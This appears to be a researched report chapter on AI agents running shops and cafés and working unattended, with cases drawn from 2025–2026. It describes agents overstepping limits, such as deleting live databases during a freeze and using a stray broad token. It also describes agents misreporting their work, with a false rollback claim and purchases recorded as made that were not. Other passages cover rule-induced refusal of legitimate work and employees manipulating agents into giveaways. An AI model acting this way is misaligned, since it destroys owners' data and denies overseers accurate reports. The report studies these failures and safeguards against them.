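One customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, which sell for $15 online, and the agent replied that it would keep the request in mind. It sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free, and continued after a customer pointed this out. When an employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal, others wanted one too, and the agent quoted prices without checking what the cubes would cost. The shop's biggest loss came from buying many metal cubes and selling them for less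 than it had paid.

Customers also persuaded the agent to give discounts. It gave employees 25% off, although they made up about 99% of its customers. At that discount, any item marked up by less than a third sells at a loss. When an employee questioned the policy, the agent agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

The agent also invented facts. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. On 31 March it described a conversation about restocking with "Sarah" at Andon Labs, where nobody of that name worked. The next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. The episode ended after the agent wrote a note about an invented meeting with Anthropic's security team, in which it explained everything as an April Fool's joke. Anthropic does not know what triggered the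 episode.

Claudius quickly found suppliers of unusual products and refused orders for harmful substances. Anthropic still concluded that it would not hire the agent, though it expected better tools and models to fix many of the faults.

### Procedures and a manager

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the December report on the second phase, describes a larger business with two machines in San Francisco, one in New York and one in London. Claudius now ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. It had a system for tracking customers and orders, a browser for comparing suppliers, and an inventory list that always showed what each item had cost. It could also collect payment before ordering. But Anthropic still gave it no way to pay suppliers, so that it would always have to check with a person before buying.

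Anthropic counts fixed procedures among the most effective changes. For example, Claudius had to research a new product's price and delivery time before quoting them. It then quoted higher prices and later delivery dates, but both were more realistic. Adding a second agent to handle custom clothing and other branded goods also helped, probably because Claudius could then concentrate on food and drinks.

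A third agent, Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive. It set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items fell by half. But Cash approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Each of these costs the shop the whole sale, while a discount costs only part of it. Anthropic suspects that the business became profitable in spite of Cash, which ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses.

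The two agents sometimes exchanged messages all night while nobody was awake to stop them, and each message used tokens. The agents drifted into talk of "eternal transcendence", and in one message an agent celebrated a stretch of 12 hours and 47 minutes.

The experiment can't separate the effects of these changes because Anthropic kept altering the models, tools and instructions. The customers, who were Anthropic employees, also grew tired of pressing for deals, which would have improved the shop's results even if the agent had learned nothing.

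The sums were also small. In one message, Cash reported revenue of $2,649.20 towards a third-quarter target of $15,000. (It gave the remaining gap as $12,287.25, about $64 too low.) At Cash's minimum margin of 50%, those sales would have left about $1,325 after paying for the goods, enough to pay somebody $50 an hour for 26 hours. Anthropic says the agents still needed a great deal of human support to stock the shelves and sort out problems with customers, but it doesn't say how many hours this took. The shop was probably profitable only because it paid little or nothing for that help.

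### Customers who try to cheat

Much of that trouble came from employees testing the agents for fun. An engineer proposed a contract to lock in a price for onions in January. Cash worked out terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, with the two sides exchanging the difference if the market price moved. A 1958 law bans trading in onion futures in the United States, and the agents dropped the plan only when another employee told them about the law. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security officer for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Another employee convinced Claudius, without evidence, that a colleague had won a vote to become chief executive, and the people running the experiment had to step in.

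Anthropic then handed the shop to reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*, who tried the setups from both phases. They talked the agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and all its stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026).

A later test went better. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how about 25 journalists at *Fortune* tried to trick Vendo, an Andon Labs agent buying supplies for a conference. Vendo refused to buy firearms and marijuana, and it rejected a forged letter of approval from senior staff, written on hotel notepaper. Rejecting the letter is better evidence of progress than refusing those purchases, because the first Claudius had also refused harmful orders, although it gave away tungsten.

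Vendo had more trouble with its ordinary work. When dozens of requests arrived at once, it lost track of several orders and recorded items as bought when they weren't. An owner who checked only its records would have thought those supplies were already on their way. It ordered everything the night before the conference, and the goods arrived barely in time. Lukas Petersson, Andon Labs' chief executive, told Lichtenberg that the agent is very good at a single task but gets overwhelmed by a hundred in parallel.

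### A boutique and a café

Andon Market opened in San Francisco on 10 April 2026 with a budget of $100,000. An agent called Luna, which runs on Anthropic's models, orders the goods, sets prices, hires staff and schedules their shifts. Its instructions are to work around the clock and make decisions on its own. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) found many candles, high prices and no price tags.

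After about four months, the shop had taken in around $25,000 from 800 products and spent about $26,000 on model use alone, according to Schäfer's *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*, which draws on a report in *Der Spiegel*. That is about $31 in sales and $32.50 in model costs per product, before the cost of goods, rent and wages.

Just under $62,000 of the budget remained, but that balance almost certainly leaves out some of the costs. Even if the shop spent all its revenue as well as the other $38,000 of the budget, it paid out only about $63,000. Four months' rent at $7,500 a month and the model bill add up to $56,000. The remaining $7,000 would have to cover the stock and two full-time workers, whose wages would be about $27,000 at $20 an hour. Andon Labs formally employs the workers and guarantees their pay, so it presumably bears part of the cost.

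The workers also correct the agent. Under Luna's plan, customers would have had to ask for every price by telephone, but the staff overruled it and put up price tags so the shop could keep going. Luna still sets the prices, and it charged $48 for a book with a printed price of $25. It had not obtained a permit for the awning and sign, and one employee told *Der Spiegel* that a human manager would have done so long ago. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reported that in August Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but somebody first had to remind it of the lateness policy it had written.

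These results may be unfair to the agent because the shop is partly a demonstration. The store lead told Axios that they weren't pushing sales (*We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to*, 2026). On the other hand, some customers come only because an AI runs the shop. *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's own words, acknowledges this and says curiosity won't sustain a three-year lease.

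The Stockholm café opened in mid-April with a budget of just over $21,000 and an agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini. Mona arranged the electricity and internet, advertised for baristas and got a permit for outdoor seating (Landymore, 2026, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*). It was bad at ordering supplies. It bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees, and on some days it ordered bread too late, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Mona also ordered 120 eggs, although the café had no stove, according to Andon Labs, quoted in Willison (2026), *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*. The baristas put its strangest purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf where customers could see them.

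Andon Labs blames the repeated orders on the limited amount of text the model can process at once. When an old order drops out of that text, the agent has no record of it. An inventory list like the one Claudius received should help prevent repeated orders, but it wouldn't help the agent recognize that eggs need a stove.

By May the café had sold just over $5,700 worth of goods and had less than $5,000 of its budget left, though The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *The barista is human* (2026) noted that much of the money went to one-time setup costs. In November the café had fewer than 10 purchases on most days, and on many days its tokens cost at least as much as it took in, according to Tuutti (2026) in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*. Setup costs can't explain these later figures. A human manager might also have failed with so few customers, and new shops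 often lose money at first. But a human manager's pay would replace the token bill, whereas Mona's café pays for tokens and still needs people to correct the orders.

Andon Labs expects both businesses to become profitable as models improve, according to *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), a Japanese summary of its September announcement. The announcement introduced Pion, a system that lets outsiders on a waiting list hand businesses over to agents. Andon Labs therefore has a commercial interest in the idea, although it has been open about the losses and displays the boutique's finances in the shop. Petersson makes his strongest claim about vending machines, which he doubts people could run much better than agents do. He concedes that agents do best in simple businesses.

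### Scores in a simulated business

Before trying a real shop, Andon Labs built Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a model runs a vending-machine business for a year over tens of thousands of steps. The model sets prices, negotiates with suppliers and, in some versions, competes with other agents. According to Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*, Andon Labs has run the simulation hundreds of times per model.

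The first models did poorly. Claude Sonnet 3.5 concluded that someone had hacked its bank account and tried to contact the FBI. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 became the first model to beat the human baseline, and technews reports that new models have kept breaking the record, with no sign of levelling off. Yet the boutique and the café, which opened 11 months after Opus 4's result, lost money. The comparison is harsh because both have rent and wages to pay, but even Claudius, which ran a real vending business, needed rescuing throughout 2025.

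Anthropic found that simulations "only get you so far" because they contain only the events their designers thought of. Few designers would have included an illegal onion contract or a disputed election for chief executive, and real customers invent new tricks when the old ones stop working.

Mistakes in one simulated run also don't carry over to the next, which starts with a full bank balance. Suppose nine runs each earn $1,000 and a tenth loses $3,000. The average profit is $600, which looks healthy. But the owner of a single real shop would have a one-in-ten chance of losing $3,000, and after that loss would still have to settle with suppliers and customers.

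### Prices without a test suite

When one of Bun's agents broke something, a failing test usually revealed it during the same project. When Claudius sold a cube too cheaply, nothing signalled the mistake, because the payment went through and the customer was pleased. The inventory list with purchase costs let Claudius see this mistake before the sale, and software could also block any price below cost. Collecting payment in advance protects the shop from customers who never pay.

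Other mistakes are harder to write rules against. A promised delivery date proves wrong only when the day comes, and a contract with an excellent margin can still be illegal. Andon Labs co-founder Axel Backlund says in *When an AI agent opens a new store* that Luna can do each of a shopkeeper's tasks but may lack something more strategic. That would fit the weaker results METR found on work that requires judgment.

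Prices that are too high are especially hard to detect because customers simply leave. Suppose a price rise drives away one buyer in ten. Andon Market sold about seven products a day, and its sales would vary by chance even at constant prices. If purchases are independent, the shop would need nearly four months at each price to distinguish the drop from chance (at two standard deviations), and would pay about $30,000 in rent during each period.

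## Agents that deleted data or caused outages

When Claudius sold a metal cube too cheaply, the shop lost a little money. An agent with access to a live database can do far more damage with a single command. In four cases from 2025 and 2026, agents deleted business records, part of a cloud service, a researcher's mail and the contents of a website. In at least three of these cases, a person was working with the agent or following what it did, which is more supervision than an agent working overnight would have.

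### A database deleted during a freeze

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was testing Replit, a platform where an agent builds applications from a user's descriptions. His app and its database of executive contacts both ran inside Replit, according to a Fast Company article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, and the agent could change both. Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze", meaning the agent was not to change anything without his approval. On the ninth day he discovered that the agent had deleted the live database anyway, Tom's Hardware reported. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and more than 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025).

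The freeze was an instruction that evidently no software enforced. Replit also did not yet automatically separate the development database from the live one, so an agent working on new features could access the real records.

The agent told Lemkin that Replit's rollback function, which restores an earlier version, would not work in this case. That was false, and Lemkin got the data back, so the lasting loss was small, mostly time and trust. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already described rollback as covering database changes. Lemkin told Fortune that in future he would challenge such a statement instead of relying on it.

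Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. Replit began separating development and live databases automatically, improved its rollback system and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. Masad also promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation, according to NDTV.

### A 13-hour outage at Amazon Web Services

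Amazon took a different position on a December 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud-computing business. The Financial Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make certain changes to a customer-facing system. According to The Standard's summary, the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment" in which the system ran, and the interruption lasted 13 hours. The published accounts do not give the engineers' exact instruction.

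By default, Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts. Amazon said the engineer involved had "broader permissions than expected", according to a copy of the newspaper's article, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* reports that AWS did not require a second person to review such changes at the time.

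The service came back, and none of the reports mentions lost data. In its public reply, Amazon said the outage affected only Cost Explorer, a tool that shows customers what they spend on AWS, in one of AWS's 39 regions, and that no customers had inquired about it. Amazon blamed a misconfigured role (a set of permissions) and said the same could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It then made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

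Employees told the Financial Times that another Amazon assistant, Q Developer, had been involved in an earlier outage. Amazon publicly called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". But according to The Decoder, Amazon also said that the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service", which suggests that something did go wrong internally.

### A researcher's inbox

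In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent deleted email from the inbox of Summer Yue, a Meta researcher who works on AI safety. Yue had told the agent, which ran on a Mac mini, to ask for confirmation before acting. It did so for weeks in a test inbox, but in her real inbox it lost the instruction and began deleting messages. Yue wrote that she had to run to the computer to stop it, Goldman reported.

No technical safeguard blocked the agent from deleting mail without approval. Goldman does not report whether Yue recovered any of the mail. Yue blamed herself, calling it a "rookie mistake".

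### A live database treated as scratch space

Models have improved a great deal since then, but the same kind of accident still happens. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) describes how Claude Opus 5 wiped a personal website's database in July 2026. The developer had connected the agent directly to the live database and let it run commands and fix problems with the site's content and data structure.

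The agent used Prisma, a tool for managing the structure of databases. To detect changes in that structure, Prisma can empty a "shadow" database and replay a list of past changes in it. The agent gave Prisma the address of the live database as the shadow, so Prisma emptied the live database and began rebuilding it from an outdated list. All 22 tables lost their contents, including users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. Two tables disappeared because the list did not include them.

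This agent reported its mistake within minutes and said it was at fault. The developer restored most of the information from backups and other copies but still had to rebuild the site. A separate test database, or an account without permission to change the live database, would have prevented the loss. The story is based on the developer's own Reddit post, and Antipov includes no response from Anthropic.

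### Broad credentials and lost instructions

An agent can do whatever its credentials allow, even if the task needs much less. On 24 April 2026, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was working for PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. It was in a staging environment, a copy of a system used to test changes, when it ran into a credential problem and tried to solve it alone. Techzine reports that the agent used an API token, a kind of password for software, that PocketOS had intended for one limited function. The token gave broad control over the company's account with Railway, its hosting provider.

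An AI coding agent deleted PocketOS's live database and backups in nine seconds, causing a 30-hour outage, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The agent used a stray token it had found while working on a staging task. A person might have used the token too, but would probably have first questioned why the task needed it. Railway's chief executive helped restore data within an hour of joining the public discussion, but a full reconstruction would take weeks, according to ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026).

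Yue's case shows a different weakness. When the transcript of a run gets too long for the model, many harnesses replace the older part with a summary, which is called compaction. If the summary says that the agent is cleaning up an inbox but omits "ask before deleting", the agent continues without that restriction. Compaction is the most likely explanation here, since a real inbox usually holds far more text than a test one. Weeks of success in the test inbox would then have been weak evidence that the agent was safe, because the transcript never grew long enough to be compacted. Compaction can't remove permissions that the harness or the mail service enforces, because they don't depend on the transcript.

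### False reports and fast damage

After the deletion, Replit's agent wrote to Lemkin that it had "panicked" and destroyed months of work, but Lemkin had been working with it for only nine days, and the data was recoverable. A model produces such explanations as it does all its text, by generating what is plausible, so they are weak evidence of what caused a mistake or how bad it was. This matters more when an agent works alone, because its morning report may be the only thing the owner reads. Agents can report their own errors, as Claude did promptly and apparently accurately after the Prisma accident, but an owner can't count on it. Logs from the database or the hosting provider are a better record if the agent can't edit them.

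Even an owner who is watching may be too slow to stop an agent. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes a coding agent that had to rebuild a test environment while repairing software for analysing stock options. It mistook links to other folders for ordinary folders, followed them into the live files and deleted about 48,000 of them. The deletion took 103 seconds, according to the headline of TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. At that rate, about 466 files a second, someone who needed 30 seconds to notice and stop the agent would have lost about 14,000 files. The accident also ruined the project's stored history, and the developer had no remote backup.

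Watching the agent would not have prevented the deletion at PocketOS, because it took only a single request. A human on the loop can stop an agent that goes wrong slowly, but stopping a fast deletion requires a limit set before the run begins.

### Whether the agent or the access rules were at fault

Amazon argues that access rules caused its outage. It says Kiro could delete the environment only because a role allowed it, and that a person with the same role could have made the same mistake. Amazon called it "a coincidence that AI tools were involved". Software without a language model can also cause serious outages. Two months earlier, AWS had a 15-hour outage that disrupted Alexa, Snapchat and Venmo, and Amazon blamed a bug in its automation software, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

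Gizmodo replied that a person could have made the same error, but the agent was the one that made it. The access rules made the deletion possible but don't explain why the agent chose it. Companies give experienced engineers broad permissions partly because they trust those engineers not to use all of them. An agent that works under an engineer's permissions gets the same access, even if nobody has tested its judgement.

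Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. To settle that, it would have to publish how many changes people and agents each make and how many go wrong. Even at the same error rate, an agent that issues more commands than a person would cause accidents more often. If one command in 10,000 is destructive, an engineer who issues 100 a day would cause an accident every 100 working days on average, while an agent that issues 500 a night would cause one every 20 nights.

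Neither side is neutral. Amazon sells Kiro and had set a goal for 80% of its developers to use AI tools every week, while the newspaper relied on unnamed employees, some of whom were sceptical of the tools. Amazon's explanation is more useful for preventing the next accident, because a company can fix an access role in an afternoon but can't correct a model's judgement. However, it leaves out the agent's error rate, which matters when deciding whether to give an agent an engineer's access.

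### Rare errors across many actions

In Anthropic's data on tool calls, discussed earlier, 0.8% of actions looked irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 500 actions a night would take about four irreversible ones, or nearly 1,500 a year. Most would do no harm, such as sending a correct email. If one in 1,000 irreversible actions caused serious damage, a single agent would cause a serious accident about every 250 nights, which its owner might accept or never experience. A company with 100 such agents would have one about every two and a half nights.

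Whether the agents are still worthwhile depends on how much their accidents cost. If a night's work is worth $50 more than it costs to run and check, an agent earns $12,500 over 250 nights. If it averages one serious accident in that time, it loses money when the average accident costs more than $12,500. Running more agents doesn't change this threshold, but the losses show up sooner. The owner of a single agent could see six months of gains before discovering that it loses money.

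The 0.8% figure is an average over many kinds of work, and many of the agents in the sample had a person involved. An agent that only reads logs might never do anything irreversible, while one that answers customers does so with every message. Reversibility also depends on the system around the agent. A deletion that would be a disaster for one company could be a nuisance for another with a good backup, and Claude, which classified the actions, could rarely have known whether there was one.

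Errors are unevenly spread across nights. One misunderstanding about folders led to 48,000 deletions in a row, so a long record without accidents can end with a very large one. A small team can often recover from a mistake, but at a company like Amazon one bad deployment can affect millions of customers, as Fortune (2026) observed.

Reported incidents can't provide a better rate, because that would also require a count of the runs that went well. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused harm with no attacker involved, but Cyera sells protection against such damage. Companies may also keep their own accidents quiet, and the press may blame agents for things they didn't do.

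In October 2026, unnamed sources told the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet that an agent had erased a finished season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige* (Örn, 2026, *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*). Two days later, Prada (2026) reported in *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show’s Entire Season* that the broadcaster, TV4, blamed human error and a failed backup. TV4 explicitly denied that an agent had deleted the footage (Priestley, 2026, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*).

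*Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the failures at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and Apple in November 2026 appeared to come from routine updates, security patches and other malfunctions. That wave of outages is therefore not evidence against agents either. AI may have contributed indirectly, because it finds security holes that companies then rush to patch, and hurried patches can cause new faults.

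### Limits that work while everyone is asleep

*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 142 studies of the security of AI-assisted programming. It found that risk grows with an agent's authority to act, and that most proposed defences rely on a model's judgement. It lists enforceable limits on an agent's authority among the open research problems. Several simple limits already exist, and none needs a person present during the run.

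**Separate test environments** keep experiments away from live data, but only if nothing connects the two. Three of the accidents above began with test work. PocketOS's agent was in a staging environment, the agent that deleted 48,000 files was rebuilding a test environment, and Claude treated a live database as a temporary one. In each case, a token, a folder link or a database address connected the test work to the live system. If the test machine has no live credentials or links to live files, an agent that confuses the two environments can't damage live data. Tests of safeguards need the same isolation. In August 2026, Claude deleted a developer's 700 GB home directory during such a test, according to the Tom's Hardware headline *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*.

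**Narrow permissions** limit the damage when separation fails. An agent should have its own account instead of an engineer's, with read-only access unless the job requires more. Antipov's article also recommends read-only access as the default for databases. The agent that repaired the invoice export, for example, needed to read the code and save changes to its own branch, but not to delete customer records. An agent with narrow permissions sometimes lacks one it needs, and the job then waits until morning.

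Backups make many data losses recoverable, as long as the agent's credentials can't delete the backups too. PocketOS lost its database and backups together. Owners also have to practise restoring the data, because a backup can fail unnoticed, as TV4's did. A company that backs up once a day would lose 12 hours of data in an average accident and up to 24 in the worst case. Backups can't undo a message or payment that has already gone out.

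**Delayed deletion** hides data immediately but erases it only after a set period, such as 30 days. If Yue's mail service had worked this way and the agent had been unable to erase messages early, she could have stopped the agent and restored everything. The owner has to notice the loss before the period ends, and the data takes up storage until then. A similar delay can hold outgoing emails until 9 a.m., but this loses much of the benefit of having an agent answer customers overnight.

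**Limits on spending and quantity** cap how much a run can do. A nightly budget of $200 cannot prevent a bad purchase, but it limits losses from direct purchases to $200 a night. With a limit of 100 deletions per run, the agent that deleted 48,000 files would have been stopped after about a fifth of a second. That limit would not have protected PocketOS, where one request deleted everything, so the most destructive commands need an outright ban.

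### AgentGuard

In *AGENTGUARD*, Dai and Wang (2026) by contrast gave the agent better instructions. Their system derives rules from records of past failures, and they condensed 461 failures into 15 rules. Each rule specifies when it applies, what the agent must not do, any exceptions, and what to do instead. The agent loads only the rules relevant to its current work. One rule has the agent preview which files a command will affect and reject the command if the effect is unexpectedly broad. That rule might have prevented the deletion of the 48,000 files.

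The researchers tested the rules on 100 programming tasks that had not been used to write them. Each task included one planted problem, such as an unsafe request, a missing file or an ambiguous instruction. Claude Code, running the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, attempted every task three times with the rules and three times without. Three reviewers judged all 600 runs. They called a run abnormal if, for example, the agent exceeded its task, damaged the project or reported a result without evidence.

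| Share of runs | Without AgentGuard | With AgentGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal behaviour | 69.0% | 26.7% |
| Planted problem handled correctly | 25.0% | 62.7% |
| All legitimate work completed | 49.0% | 42.0% |
| Legitimate work refused or abandoned | 0% | 19.3% |
| Fully successful | 21.7% | 35.0% |

The rules cut abnormal runs by more than half and raised the cost per run only from $0.158 to $0.162. Because more runs succeeded, the cost per fully successful run fell from about $0.73 to $0.46. The main drawback was that the agent refused or abandoned legitimate work in almost a fifth of runs. Completed legitimate work fell from 49% to 42%, a drop small enough to be due to chance. For unattended work, this caution is often worthwhile, since someone can finish an abandoned job in the morning but may not be able to restore a deleted database.

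The rates are a poor guide to ordinary work because every task contained a planted problem. All the runs also started from the same software project, and a stronger model might gain less from the rules. The reviewers could see which runs had used AgentGuard, and this may have influenced their judgements.

AgentGuard's rules are text that the model reads, like Lemkin's freeze and Yue's request for confirmation. They don't change permissions or block commands, and the agent still behaved abnormally in 80 of the 300 runs that used them. The rules can reduce how often an agent attempts something destructive, but the owner still needs to restrict permissions and keep backups for when it does.

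## What it costs to check an agent's code

Narrow permissions and backups can keep an agent from destroying data, but they don't show whether the code it wrote overnight is good. Tests can check part of that with little effort. But maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a software project, would have rejected roughly half of the agent-written changes METR showed them, all of which had passed the tests. Finding the bad changes takes a skilled person's time, so some teams merge agents' code without reading it or have other agents review it.

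### Code that passed the tests but not the review

METR's study, published in March 2026, used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. On this benchmark, a change counts as correct if it passes a set of tests. METR recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 changes that five AI models had written for 95 of the problems. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (mid-2024) to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (late 2025).

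Of the 296 changes, 265 had passed the tests. METR included the other 31 to see whether good work was failing the tests, and found that this happened for only one of 27 problems. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written a change. They either accepted it or asked for revisions, and gave their main reason.

Maintainers can disagree even about good code, so METR set a baseline by having them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model whose changes were accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. On this scale, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

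Some of the rejected changes didn't solve the problem, and some broke code elsewhere in the project. Others worked but were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. Poor style slows later work on the code, while a fix that doesn't work becomes an escaped error once somebody merges and releases it. The improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than Anthropic's models.

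METR cautions that each agent had only one attempt, whereas a human developer would usually read the comments and revise. The results therefore don't show that these agents were unable to write acceptable code, and METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults. A second attempt would still take more of the reviewer's time, because they would have to read another version.

The tests may also reject good code more often than METR's 27 problems suggest. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026), a review of research on coding agents, describes OpenAI's audit of 138 tasks that one leading model did not consistently solve, all from the same benchmark. About 82 had serious faults in the tests or the problem description.

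All five models in METR's study are now out of date. METR saw weak signs that maintainers' acceptance was rising more slowly than test scores, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when it counted only the best model at each date. FrontierCode 2.0 is a newer coding benchmark from Cognition, which makes the Devin coding agent. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Sol nearly matches GPT-6.2 Astra on this benchmark and costs a quarter as much per token. This doesn't show how often a project's own maintainers would accept code from either model.

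### Forty changes a night

If a company's agents propose 40 changes every night and a proper review takes 20 minutes, reviewing them all would take more than 13 hours. A reviewer with three hours a day would get through nine and leave 31 waiting. After five nights the backlog would be 155 changes, or about 17 working days of reviewing. By then other people and agents would have altered some of the same files, so some of the waiting changes would need to be redone and reviewed again.

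Three hours is more than most engineers spend on code review in a day. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) cites research that found developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours reviewing colleagues' code. That is 48 to 72 minutes of an eight-hour day, so the company would need about 11 to 17 engineers to review one night's changes in a day.

Rejections slow the queue further. If reviewers send back half of the changes at each review, a change needs two reviews on average to be approved. Each merged change then takes 40 minutes of reviewing, and the reviewer who completes nine reviews a day approves only four or five changes.

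Agents save some of the work around a review. Bhati reports that the average change at Google takes its author about 60 minutes of active work between sending it for review and submitting it. An agent could answer many of the comments and make the corrections, but somebody still has to write the comments.

Agents also make each review harder. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Position* that agents' solutions to SWE-bench Verified problems were consistently longer than human ones. They also point out that when an agent writes both the code and its tests, the tests are no longer independent evidence, so the reviewer has to check whether they capture what the user wanted. The presence of tests is also a poor guide to whether the code works. Bhati describes a 2026 study in which agents wrote tests about as often on tasks they failed as on tasks they solved.

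A company with one reviewer could limit its agents to nine changes a night, cut each review to four and a half minutes, or merge 31 of the 40 changes unread.

### Merged with no visible reviewer

Many projects already merge agents' work without a recorded human review. Amplifying, which publishes an index of coding agents' activity on GitHub, examined 230 agent-written pull requests merged in May and June 2026. It included only projects that belonged to an organisation or had at least 10 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks. It found that 44.3% of the pull requests had no human reviewer. For a random sample of that size, the margin of error would be about six percentage points.

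A person had reviewed 87.5% of the changes from Cursor and 78.3% of those from GitHub Copilot, but only 38.7% from OpenAI's Codex and 33.3% from Claude Code. Codex's changes took 11 minutes to merge, compared with 4.3 hours for Cursor's. Most of each agent's changes did not modify the project's tests. These comparisons are rough because the index is still a preview and an agent's review rate can be based on as few as 10 changes.

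Someone may have read the code even when GitHub shows no reviewer. A person using Claude Code on their own computer may read each edit there, then open the pull request and merge it alone. Conversely, a recorded approval may follow a 10-second glance. The index's 44% figure therefore measures how often projects skip a second person's recorded review, and doesn't establish that 44% of the code went in unread.

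### How much agent code people keep

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) looked at an earlier stage, when a developer decides which of the agent's lines to commit. The developers had installed a tool that logs their sessions with coding agents and links each session to the resulting commits. By September 2026 the data covered almost 18,000 sessions in 707 public projects. The researchers replayed the agents' edits in order, labelled the lines the agents had written, and checked which of those lines were committed.

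Only 59.4% of the lines the agents wrote survived until the commit. Developers deleted about 30% of the agents' lines, and the agents overwrote most of the others that were lost, typically after the user had asked for something different. In the first release of the data, in April, the survival rate was 44.3%. Better agents may explain some of the rise, but the number of projects had also more than tripled and a smaller share of the sessions used Claude Code.

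Claude Code took a lot of supervision. Users corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts, and interrupted it in 4.5% of turns. It stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns. In an unattended run, users wouldn't catch the same problems until they reviewed the work the next morning.

In 41% of sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code, which Baumann and colleagues call vibe coding. Developers kept 65% of the agent's lines in these sessions, more than in other sessions, either because the code was better or because they checked it less closely. A security scanner found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines in vibe-coded commits, compared with 0.12 in commits people wrote alone and 0.15 in commits they wrote jointly with an agent. It is therefore more likely that developers checked the code less closely, although the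 scanner can raise false alarms and vibe coders may work on different kinds of software.

Vibe coding used a median of $2.71 worth of tokens per 100 committed lines, about three times as much as joint work. If an engineer who earns $100 an hour spent 20 minutes reviewing those lines, the review would cost $33, about 12 times as much as the tokens.

The 59.4% figure probably overstates useful output, because completely abandoned sessions leave no commit to record. The developers also chose to publish their sessions, and about 16% of them came from the logging company's own project. But some deleted code may have helped a developer find a better solution.

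### Checks that failed silently

In *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, Ferris and Bonilla (2026) studied a project whose owner could not realistically review the code. She had no formal training in software engineering, but coding agents built her a platform that a healthcare practice uses for scheduling, payroll and note-taking. Ferris and Bonilla interviewed her twice and compared her account with six months of project records.

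The owner approved the approach before an agent wrote any code. Each change then had to pass the project's tests and a review by a second agent that had not seen the first agent's conversation. The owner then tried the result in a private copy of the platform and decided whether to release it. The agents had no access to the live data. She did not trust a test just because it passed, so the project recreated faults to see whether the tests would catch them.

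The project accumulated many checks this way. Ferris and Bonilla compared them with 84 items from external security standards and US health-privacy rules and found that the checks covered 69, though covering an item does not prove that the platform is secure.

Several checks gave false reassurance. Some backup monitors confirmed that backup steps had happened, but not that a usable backup existed. One audit stopped running without reporting a failure. One report calculated its pass rate only from checks that returned a result. If 10 of 100 checks stopped running and two of the others failed, the report would show 88 out of 90, or 98%, when only 88 of the 100 had passed.

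The worst incident came from a monitor that could act on its own. It misclassified a long-running job as failed and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the platform. The owner could judge a scheduling page by using it, but she depended on software reports for backups and audits, where most of the clear failures occurred. Ferris and Bonilla do not report how many hours she spent on all this, so it is unclear whether it was cheaper than paying an engineer to review the code.

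### The argument for ending human review

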